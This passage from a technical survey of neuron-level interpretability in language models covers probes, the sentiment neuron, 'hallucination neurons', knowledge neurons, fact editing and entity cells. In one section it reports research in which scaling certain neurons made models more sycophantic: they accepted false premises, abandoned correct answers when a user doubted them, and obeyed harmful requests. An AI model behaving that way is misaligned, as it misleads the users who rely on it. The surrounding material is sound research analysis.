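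Clamping the neuron made the text worse without inducing the concept, while adding the direction did induce it. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a "Paris" direction at 20% of the residual stream's typical length moved an everyday story to a Parisian street with a view of the Eiffel Tower. At 35%, the model repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France", much as GPT-2 had repeated "bird". Both methods can therefore ruin the text when applied too strongly.

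Wu and colleagues tuned the layer and strength of their directions in the main experiments, but they don't describe doing the same for the clamped neuron, and they give no figures for how often clamping it failed. Their finding is also compatible with the 2022 results. In the "bird" example, birds appeared only after 60 units were fixed. A few units were enough to balance "he" and "she", but that only required shifting the odds between two words the model was already likely to use.

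The effect of turning a neuron up or down may depend on how the model was trained. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes models trained with only a few neurons active at a time. In one of them, amplifying a single neuron turned a story towards the topic of work, and amplifying another turned it towards energy. These are selected examples, but they suggest that single neurons can steer a model's output when training concentrates a concept in them.

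Wu and colleagues also checked whether the selective neurons they found stayed selective on new data. They measured selectivity as d′, the difference between a neuron's average activations with and without the concept, measured in standard deviations. In a representative model, d′ was about 6 on the sentences used to choose the neurons and about 2 on held-out sentences. If activations are normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, this corresponds to a fall in AUROC from almost exactly 1 to about 0.92.

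The average neuron was still a good detector on held-out data, but for several concepts the score was below the chance level that the researchers had estimated from made-up concepts. These neurons may never have been expert units. If some of them were among the clamped neurons, their failure to induce a concept is weak evidence about experts that researchers identify using hundreds of sentences.

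## Choosing neurons with a sparse classifier

Average precision scores each unit separately, so it doesn't show whether two high-scoring units carry different evidence or the same evidence. A probe trained on all the units together can account for this overlap. With a suitable penalty, the probe will also use only a few units, which researchers often treat as the neurons for the concept.

The usual probe is logistic regression. Let xᵢ be the list of activations for example i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the example contains the concept and 0 if it does not. The probe has one weight per unit, collected in the list θ, and estimates the probability of the concept as σ(θ · xᵢ), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises

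L(θ) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log σ(θ · xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(θ · xᵢ))] + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

The first part measures how badly the probe predicts the labels. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and multiplies the sum by λ. Moving a weight away from zero raises the penalty by λ per unit, so the weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it lowers the first part by more than that. The common alternative, the L2 penalty, adds up the squares of the weights. The square of a tiny weight is negligible, so L2 shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero.

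### The sentiment neuron

An L1 penalty led researchers to one of the best-known single units in a language model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network reads text one byte (usually one character) at a time, updates 4,096 units after each byte, and predicts the next byte. They then trained an L1 probe on the units' final values to tell positive reviews from negative. According to OpenAI's *unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the probe used surprisingly few units, and one of them was highly predictive on its own.

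A threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. This small gap shows only that the other units add little to this one, and they could still hold much of the same information. Radford and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that the unit holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked by deleting the unit from the probe's inputs and retraining the probe. The table gives the accuracy on four sets of reviews:

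| Units available to the probe | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All but the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| The sentiment neuron only | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Deleting the unit lowered the score by less than a point on every set. On the Stanford sentences, most probes trained on 100 random units also did better than the sentiment neuron alone. It is still remarkable that one unit nearly matches 100, but other units carry sentiment information too.

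Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the unit after the network had finished reading, so it could still influence the other units along the way. Their ablation therefore tests how much the probe depends on the unit, but not how much the network does. The evidence about the network comes from generated text. The network wrote favourable reviews when Radford and colleagues held the unit at 1, and complaints when they held it at −1. Some of the complaints included praise, such as "Great little item", perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. These samples support the causal claim, although the researchers didn't count how often the method worked or try it with other units.

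Accuracy also depends on where in the sentence researchers read the units. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each Stanford test sentence, the accuracy of the full probe fell from 91.8% to 52.2%. A probe on each unit's average over the whole sentence was slightly less accurate without the extra word, at 88.0%, but adding the word did not lower its accuracy.

### Fixing the number of neurons in advance

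An L1 penalty controls the number of neurons only indirectly, through λ. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) sets the number directly with a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. If the probe is accurate at k = 1, a single neuron detects the concept. If accuracy is poor at k = 1 but high at k = 3, the information is spread over a few neurons.

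Finding the best k neurons is hard because a layer of 2,048 neurons has about 1.4 billion possible sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first narrowed the search to neurons whose average activations differ most between positive and negative examples. For small k, they then used an algorithm that can prove no other set of the remaining neurons fits better. For larger k, they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time.

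The researchers tested over 100 concepts in seven Pythia models. In early layers, they found three neurons that all respond to "social security", but each also responds to many unrelated phrases. Because those other phrases differ between the neurons, the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they checked, as superposition predicts. In middle layers, single neurons seemed dedicated to one kind of text, such as French or Go code.

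Zeroing one French neuron in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the loss on French text by 8% and hardly changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000, zeroing one such neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. A neuron that is an excellent detector of French can therefore matter much less in the larger model.

A neuron can also score highly as a detector for one feature while often responding to another. One neuron looked like a detector for the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). But less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. Headings are so rare among randomly chosen words that they barely affected the score. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a sparse probe may leave out an important neuron because another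 neuron already supplies the same information.

### Two objections to ranking neurons with probes

Researchers often rank neurons with a probe and then judge the ranking by how well the same probe performs using only the top few neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that this mixes up the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking, and that a probe finds information the model encodes but may not use.

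Their main experiments used a multilingual version of BERT and grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender. The "neurons" were the 768 entries of the vector that BERT keeps for each word, not MLP neurons. They compared three rankings:

- *Linear* ranks neurons by the size of their weights in a linear probe.
- *Gaussian* adds one neuron at a time, choosing whichever most improves a probe that assumes normally distributed activations.
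- *Probeless* uses no probe, and ranks neurons by how much their average values differ between labels, such as past and present.

To separate the effects of probe and ranking, Antverg and Belinkov tested the linear and Gaussian probes with all three rankings, the same rankings in reverse, and a random order. They did this for 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In almost half of the combinations, every proper ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking. In the others, one probe with a random or reversed ranking could beat the other probe with its own best ranking. A researcher who compared the two methods in the usual way would have attributed the probe's effect to the ranking.

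One reason is that the Gaussian probe is better at memorising. It learned more of the arbitrary labels that the researchers gave to words than the linear probe did. Testing competing rankings with the same probe avoids this problem. For small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. Gurnee and colleagues instead answer this objection with an algorithm that doesn't depend on a ranking, because it proves that its choice is the best available.

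To test whether BERT uses the information, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons and looked at the word BERT then predicted. Zeroing did little. In most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing errors. They then tried shifting each neuron from one label towards another:

h ← h + α(q(z′) − q(z))

Here q(z) is the neuron's average for words with the current label, q(z′) is its average for the target label, and α is larger for higher-ranked neurons. A successful shift changes only the property in question, for example turning "makes" into "made" but not into "prepared". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons in the Probeless ranking succeeded in 37% of cases, while zeroing the same neurons never produced such a change.

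The Probeless ranking was usually the weakest of the three when judged by probes, but in most cases it was the best at changing BERT's predictions. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that it favours neurons the model uses. However, Probeless picks the neurons with the largest differences between averages, and the intervention adds those same differences, so some of its advantage may come from making bigger changes. The broader objection doesn't depend on this result, since a probe's accuracy doesn't show what later layers do with a neuron.

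### Neurons that predict false answers

Both objections apply to a recent claim about hallucinations, which are answers that sound plausible but are false. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons can predict them. They selected the neurons as follows:

1. Ask the model trivia questions from TriviaQA ten times each. Keep 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers falsely, without ever declining to answer.
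2. Use GPT-4o to mark the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as a name or date.
3. Measure each neuron's contribution at each token, and average it separately over the answer tokens and the other tokens.
4. Train an L1 probe to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from everything else, including the answer tokens of correct answers.
5. Keep the neurons with positive weights, which the researchers call H-Neurons.

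The contribution of neuron j is the length of what it adds, divided by the length of the MLP's whole output:

cⱼ = ‖hⱼvⱼ‖ / ‖h₁v₁ + … + hₙvₙ‖

This measure is better than the raw activation, since a very active neuron with a short output vector contributes little. But because it is a length, it doesn't distinguish between adding and subtracting the output vector, and the models all have gated MLPs, whose neurons can do either.

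For the test, Gao and colleagues used a single answer to each question, with equal numbers of correct and false answers, so chance is 50%. The table shows the accuracy of the selected neurons, with the accuracy of equally many random neurons in brackets:

| Model | Selected per 100,000 neurons | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
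| Mistral Small 24B | 1 | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The selected neurons did better than the random ones in every case but one, and they worked on biomedical questions even though the probe was trained only on trivia. This strongly supports the detection claim. However, the random neurons' results are evidence against localisation. In Gemma 3 4B, about 35 neurons picked at random predicted false trivia answers 62% of the time, so much of the signal must be spread widely.

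Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They suspected that the neurons reflect "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they seem to want at the expense of truth or safety. They measured how often the models accepted a false premise (such as a question about cats' feathers), followed misleading information in the prompt, dropped a correct answer when the user doubted it, or obeyed a harmful request. The rates of all four generally rose with the factor, and rose faster in the smaller models. Exceptions included Gemma 3 4B, which dropped correct answers more often at first and then less often as the factor increased.

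This is evidence that the neurons affect behaviour, but Gao and colleagues don't describe a comparison with scaling random neurons, although they do compare against random neurons for detection. Tripling activations may disturb a model in ways that depend little on which neurons are scaled. They also accept that just scaling the neurons up or down is not enough to control hallucination while keeping the model useful.

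To find out when the neurons arise, the researchers applied the same probes, without retraining, to the base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The probes performed well above chance in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.86 on TriviaQA in the two Mistral models. In most of the models, instruction training had also changed the weights of the H-Neurons less than those of other neurons. The signal therefore appears during pre-training. The researchers scaled the neurons only in the instruction-trained models, so they did not test whether the neurons already affect compliance in the base models.

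### The re-examination

Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They ran it separately on trivia, biomedical questions and questions people typed into a search engine. The L1 probe chose between two and nine neurons each time. Detection was better than chance in all six cases, with an AUROC of about 0.96 on biomedical questions, between 0.73 and 0.82 on trivia, and just over 0.6 on the search questions.

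Cavus and colleagues write that their results exceed the original ones on trivia and biomedical questions, but they compare different quantities. Their figure is the AUROC minus 0.5, while the original figure is the gap in accuracy between selected and random neurons. Balanced accuracy is closer to what Gao and colleagues measured. For Gemma 3 4B, it was 71.2% on trivia, compared with 76.9% in the original. On biomedical questions it was 91.6%, compared with 71.0%, but this probe had trained on biomedical questions, unlike the original.

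Switching off the selected neurons had small effects. In Gemma, it lowered the share of correct trivia answers by 2.4 points, only one point more than switching off random neurons did. In MedGemma, it lowered the share of correct biomedical answers from 48.6% to 47.7%. Switching off random neurons raised that share to 50.4%, a change twice as large, so the 0.9-point drop means little.

Switching off the "hallucination neurons" made correct answers rarer. This may be partly because the scoring counted refusals as incorrect answers. If the model had started to admit ignorance instead of inventing answers, its score would not have improved. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the neurons promote false answers. It also didn't repeat the tests of over-compliance.

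### Why L1 picks one of two similar neurons

The more serious problem is that 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma are closely correlated with neurons that were not selected. With an L1 penalty, the choice among closely correlated neurons is almost arbitrary.

Suppose neurons A and B always have identical activations, and the best prediction requires a total weight of 2 on the pair. The probe can put all the weight on A, all of it on B, or 1 on each, and its predictions will be the same. The two penalties treat these options differently:

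| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If neurons A and B have identical activations, the L2 penalty is lowest when the weight is split evenly between them, while the L1 penalty is the same for any split. If A's activations are instead always 1% larger than B's, a weight of 1.98 on A has about the same effect as a weight of 2 on B, so the L1 penalty is lowest when A has all the weight. A would appear on the list of hallucination neurons and B would not, although they carry exactly the same information. Real neurons are imperfectly correlated, and which questions happen to be in the training data can determine which neuron is selected.

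If ten neurons are nearly identical, L2 gives each about a tenth of the weight, so all ten may rank below a less informative neuron that has no copies. When Cavus and colleagues retrained the probe with L2 and selected the same number of top-ranked neurons, they recovered only 0 to 25% of the L1 selection. Correlated neurons typically cause this kind of disagreement, and it doesn't mean that the L2 list is the correct one.

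### Five checks

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for any claim that a sparse probe has located a behaviour. Overlap is defined as it is for sets of expert units, except in the third check, where it is the share of neurons selected with L1 that also rank at the top with L2.

| Check | Warning sign | What passing would rule out | Result for Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlate each selected neuron with all the others | Over 30% have a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set | That close substitutes exist | 19 of 22 (86%) |
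| Repeat the selection on resampled training data | Average overlap below 0.7 | That the choice depends on which examples were included | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Retrain with L2 | Overlap below 50% | That the choice is a product of the L1 penalty | 0 to 25% |
| Intervene on random neurons in the same layers | Similar effects | That any damage would do the same | 2.4 points lower, against 1.4 for random neurons |
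| Repeat the selection on other datasets and models | Overlap at or near zero | That the neurons are specific to one set of questions | 0 to 0.29 between datasets |

Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-offs are rules of thumb. They also suggest, but have not run, a stricter version of the fourth check, which would intervene on neurons that correlate closely with the selected ones. If this had the same effect, it would be direct evidence against localisation. None of the checks measures harm to the model's other abilities, so a set of neurons could pass all five and still be needed for much more than the behaviour being studied.

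The fifth check gave a mixed result. In Gemma, the trivia and biomedical selections shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but no neuron appeared in all three selections. One of the four, in layer 16, was also in MedGemma's biomedical selection, which makes it a good candidate for ablation on its own.

The probe that Cavus and colleagues trained on search questions reached an AUROC of 0.81 on biomedical questions, even though the neurons selected for the two sets did not overlap. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much weaker transfer with five models and a wider range of tasks: trivia, law, science, the tone of financial news, moral judgements and security flaws in code. Their probes averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the task they were trained on but only 0.563 on the other tasks. They conclude that each kind of knowledge has its own hallucination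 neurons.

A simpler explanation is that many of these errors are not hallucinations, since a model that misjudges the tone of a financial headline has not invented a fact. When a task has only a few possible answers, a probe can also do well without detecting errors. If a model says "vulnerable" too readily, for example, that answer will be wrong more often than the other, and a probe could predict errors just by detecting which answer the model gave. Such a probe wouldn't help on a different task. The transfer between the three sets of factual questions suggests that failures of recall share a signal, and the lack of transfer to other tasks suggests that this signal doesn't extend to errors in general.

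## Neurons said to store facts

The hallucination neurons were supposed to signal that an answer is false. Other researchers have made the bolder claim that a handful of neurons store a fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. This claim grew out of comparing the MLP to a kind of memory.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

A key-value memory is a list of pairs. A lookup compares the query with every key and returns a weighted sum of the values, with the most weight on those whose keys match best. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that an MLP does nearly the same calculation. A neuron's input vector wᵢ acts as the key, its output vector vᵢ as the value, and its activation f(wᵢ · x) as the weight on that value. The main difference is that the weights in a standard key-value memory add up to 1.

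To see what the keys match, Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they found the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most, and asked graduate students to describe any pattern shared by at least three of those pieces. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and an average of 3.6, so a typical neuron matched several patterns. In the lower layers, most patterns were shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, more patterns concerned meaning, such as text about television shows.

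The researchers then turned each output vector into a ranking of words, using the matrix E that the model itself uses to produce its predictions:

pᵢ = softmax(vᵢ · E)

If a neuron works like a memory entry, its top-ranked word should match the word that follows the text that most activates it. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers it happened for up to 3.5% of neurons, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small minority.

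Hundreds of neurons in a layer are usually active at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron in it. This suggests that the layer's memory blends many entries rather than looking up one stored answer. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) later found in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* that single output vectors often promote a recognisable group of words.

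### How to find a knowledge neuron

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks. The study used 27,738 facts from 34 relations, such as "capital of", with about nine wordings per relation. A typical prompt is "The capital of Ireland is ___".

They scored neurons with integrated gradients, a method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced to measure how much each input contributes to a network's output. Let P(a) be the probability of the right answer when a neuron's activation is fixed at a, and let ā be its normal activation on the prompt. The neuron's score is

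Attr = ā ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

where P′ is the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes as the activation changes. In practice, the researchers raised the activation from zero to normal in 20 steps and averaged the gradients. A single gradient at the normal activation could mislead. If a neuron has already pushed the probability close to 1, a small further change makes almost no difference, although the neuron matters a great deal.

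*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that integrated gradients scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its output at the starting point. The formula above changes only one neuron, so the score equals P(ā) − P(0), which is how much the probability of the right answer falls when that neuron alone is set to zero. If zeroing a neuron lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.60 to 0.45, its score is 0.15.

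The full procedure for one fact is:

1. Write several different prompts that ask for the fact.
2. Score every MLP neuron on each prompt, at the position of the blank.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score.
4. Keep only the neurons that pass step 3 for a large share of the prompts. Start at 70% and adjust this share until the facts in a relation have between two and five neurons on average.

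Step 4 is meant to remove neurons that respond to a particular wording or to grammar. The remaining "knowledge neurons" average 4.13 per fact and are mostly in BERT's top layers. Step 4 guarantees an average between two and five, so this number is not evidence that BERT stores facts compactly.

### What the neurons do to the answer

Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a 29% drop takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36. Making the same changes to neurons chosen for high activation instead of high attribution made almost no difference.

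The drop is partly circular evidence, because the method selects neurons that make the right answer less likely when zeroed. Dai and colleagues don't describe measuring the drop on prompts not used in the selection. The increase from doubling is better evidence, since the selection doesn't guarantee it.

They did use new text to test what activates the neurons. In web pages that mention both Ireland and Dublin, they blanked out "Dublin" and recorded the neurons' activations there, and did the same for the other facts. The average activation was 0.485, compared with 0.019 for a random blank in pages chosen only for mentioning the subject. This supports the detection claim, but a neuron that helps to predict any capital city would pass the same test.

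Some of the neurons probably work at that more general level. Two facts from the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while two from different relations shared only 0.09. BERT also has too few neurons for every fact to have its own set. At 4.13 neurons each, the 27,738 facts would need about 114,600 neurons, but BERT has only 36,864 in its MLP layers, so each neuron would have to serve about three facts from this collection alone. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) makes the same argument about language models in general, which can often reproduce more facts than they have neurons.

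Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from the neurons' output vectors and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, but this never happened when they edited random neurons. However, random neurons may hardly be active on the prompt, in which case editing their output vectors would have little effect. A fairer test of whether the knowledge neurons held the old fact would compare them with other neurons that are equally active.

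Deleting a whole relation worked more cleanly. When the researchers set the output vectors of 20 "place of birth" neurons to zero, BERT's perplexity doubled on birthplaces and rose by 1% on other relations.

### The same method finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the method to grammar. They asked BERT to choose between "those" and "that" in sentences such as "Carl cures ___ horses". The method identified the same neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", but not for any noun paired with "this" or "that". Zeroing this neuron also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not used those words. By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammar was about as localised as facts, and in the same layers.

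The plural neuron's effects don't match the rules of grammar exactly. Zeroing it lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but usually comes before a plural one. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store patterns in which words occur together, and that these patterns are not knowledge.

The grammar result shows that the method can't identify a store of facts, not that facts are stored elsewhere. The method scores neurons by their effect on one word, so it will find high-scoring neurons for any word the model predicts well. Whether a reliable link between "Ireland", "capital" and "Dublin" counts as knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined.

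A more damaging finding is that changing these neurons usually fails to change the answer as intended. Zeroing the number neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. Niu and colleagues also cite an evaluation of knowledge neuron edits on two larger models and two collections of facts, where the edits produced the intended answer 1.7% to 47.9% of the time.

### Edits that do not carry over

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME (rank-one model editing), a stronger method that changes the output matrix of a whole MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer for a given subject. ROME edits usually survive a simple rewording of the prompt. The researchers checked whether two expected consequences of an edit also held. A model edited to give linguistics as the field of the philosopher Anaxagoras should also identify him as a linguist, and one edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada should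 complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada".

| Model | Edited prompt | Same fact in other terms | Same fact in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96% to 99.8% | 52% | 24% to 25% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 58% | 33% to 34% |

The reverse test is too strict. Making Rome the capital of Canada doesn't stop it from being the capital of Italy, yet the test counts the edit as a failure unless the model now prefers "Canada" to "Italy". The test that states the fact in other terms doesn't have this flaw, but the edits still failed it more than 40% of the time. ROME can change what follows a phrase without changing everything that depends on the fact, so a successful edit is limited evidence of where a model stores its knowledge.

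### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Researchers chose which layer to edit with ROME by causal tracing, a way of locating facts by damaging the input and repairing part of the network. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original output of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token and measure how much of the lost probability returns. If much of it returns, those layers carried information about the fact.

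If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, the usual choice for edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

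These numbers slightly exaggerate the point, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers repeated the test with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation was left to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

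Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They still think causal tracing helps show where a model carries a fact while it processes a prompt, which is a different question from where best to edit that fact.

The experiment concerns layers rather than single neurons, but the lesson applies to both. Changing a fact by editing its knowledge neurons shows that those neurons can control the answer. It doesn't show that the fact was stored in them, or that editing other neurons would have worked less well.

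### The defenders' revision

Some knowledge-neuron researchers accept much of this criticism and have changed the theory. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether different wordings of a question lead to the same neurons. For each fact, they calculated the share of all the neurons found that came up for more than one wording. By their cut-off, 42% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B. Even for the facts classed as consistent in Llama 3 8B, the average share was only about 0.16 to 0.19.

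Chen and colleagues conclude that, for most facts, the neurons are tied to the particular question rather than the fact. Noise in the method could produce the same result. They counted a fact as inconsistent only if three attribution methods agreed, but all three are forms of integrated gradients and may share its weaknesses.

Their editing experiment is more persuasive, because it measures what the neurons do. The table shows the effect of deleting the neurons for inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B. The middle three columns are scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

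| Neurons deleted | Fact erased in the original wording | Fact erased in other wordings | Unrelated facts preserved | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those with high, steady scores across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Deleting the neurons for one wording barely affected the other wordings, and deleting the neurons for every wording damaged the model. The last row shows the method that Chen and colleagues propose, which is the best compromise. But it resembles the filter in step 4 of the original procedure, and its success suggests that even inconsistent facts share some neurons across wordings.

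They also argue that the attention blocks select which neurons are used to answer a question, which would make knowledge neurons one part of a longer process. Suppressing the strongest attention scores reduced the activations of the neurons for the question's current wording, but hardly affected those for other wordings or random neurons.

### Several sets for one fact, one set for several languages

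*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reported that separate sets of neurons can hold the same fact. It called these "degenerate" knowledge neurons, after a term from biology for different parts that can do the same job. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024), by the same group, defines the sets as degenerate if any one of them is enough for the model to express the fact, and the model fails to express it only when all of them are suppressed.

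Such backups would explain why zeroing a few neurons rarely changes an answer. They fit the redundancy Yavuz found with questions about capitals, and they count against the localisation claim. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) expresses the same view in its title.

A neuron that stores a fact, and not just a phrase, should also work in more than one language. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* and *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2024) both look for such neurons by finding the relevant neurons in each language and keeping those that all the languages share. An overlap alone proves little, since some neurons are active on almost any text. *Language Representation Projection* (2023) makes a better comparison, finding that in a multilingual version of BERT, Chinese and English prompts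 shared considerably more knowledge neurons when they were about the same relation than when they were about different ones. Chinese and English answers use different characters, so these neurons can't just be promoting one written word. But the comparison doesn't show that two facts with the same relation, such as those with the answers Dublin and Paris, have different neurons.

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds neurons specific to a relation, in a study of 12 relations in Llama 2. The model lost more facts as more of a relation's neurons were switched off. Some neurons mattered for two relations with little in common, and switching off some of one relation's neurons improved the model's answers about another.

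### Neurons that recur for every fact

Researchers still use the original attribution method. For example, *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses it to find neurons for knowledge about social bias, and then strengthens them. But *Darkness Visible* (2026) challenges the method's results. It applies the method to the last layer of a model on 20 prompts with answers as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, which would not happen if each neuron stored one fact.

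Four of those eight neurons have the same numbers (1611, 2044, 2173 and 2910) as neurons that Niu and colleagues found in the last layer of GPT-2 when they searched for neurons associated with masculine pronouns and singular verbs. If they are the same neurons, the method selects them for both grammar and facts.

*Darkness Visible* also reports that zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points, and concludes that the neurons route information rather than store it. The rise is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives a neuron a positive score only if removing it alone lowers that probability. The ranking may have ignored the sign of the scores, or the neurons may interact when zeroed together. The recurrence of the same neurons is therefore stronger evidence than the rise in probability.

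### Neurons for a subject instead of a fact

The causal part of the original claim, that changing a few neurons can make a particular answer more or less likely, has held up best. The idea that each fact has its own small set of neurons has held up less well. The strongest recent evidence for dedicated neurons concerns the people and places that facts are about.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond to one person, place or organisation whatever the question. They gave the model many phrases about each of 200 well-known subjects, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They measured each neuron's activation at the end of the name and rescaled it to z, the number of standard deviations from its average on unrelated text. They then ranked the neurons by

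S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

which favours neurons that respond both strongly and steadily. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the subjects. The top neuron for Barack Obama stayed the same for most variant spellings of his name, and the neuron for Paris was similarly stable across languages.

To test what an entity cell does, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They gave X the average vector of many subjects and then activated one subject's cell. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name. The right answer was among the model's five most likely next words 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another subject's cell or none. They chose the activation strength separately for each subject, which inflates the result but is unlikely to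 explain such a large gap.

The evidence that the model needs these cells is weaker. Yona and colleagues multiplied a cell's activation by a negative number, and for 131 of the 200 subjects this damaged recall of that subject without disrupting the model. With a multiplier of −3, recall of facts about Obama fell to 12% of normal, while recall of facts about Trump barely changed. But a negative multiplier makes the cell subtract what it normally adds, which could cancel the same information coming from other neurons. Setting the activation to zero would be the proper test of necessity, because it would only remove the cell's contribution.

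An entity cell also doesn't contain the answer to a question. Activating the Obama cell identifies the subject for later layers, which still have to supply his wife's name. That would fit the criticism in *Precise Localization of Memories* that edits guided by causal tracing often take effect whenever the subject appears, regardless of which relation the question asks about. The effects of entity cells were also weaker and less consistent in the other six models that Yona and colleagues tested, so Qwen2.5-7B may be unusual in having a neuron that works alone for so many subjects.

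## Neurons tied to particular languages

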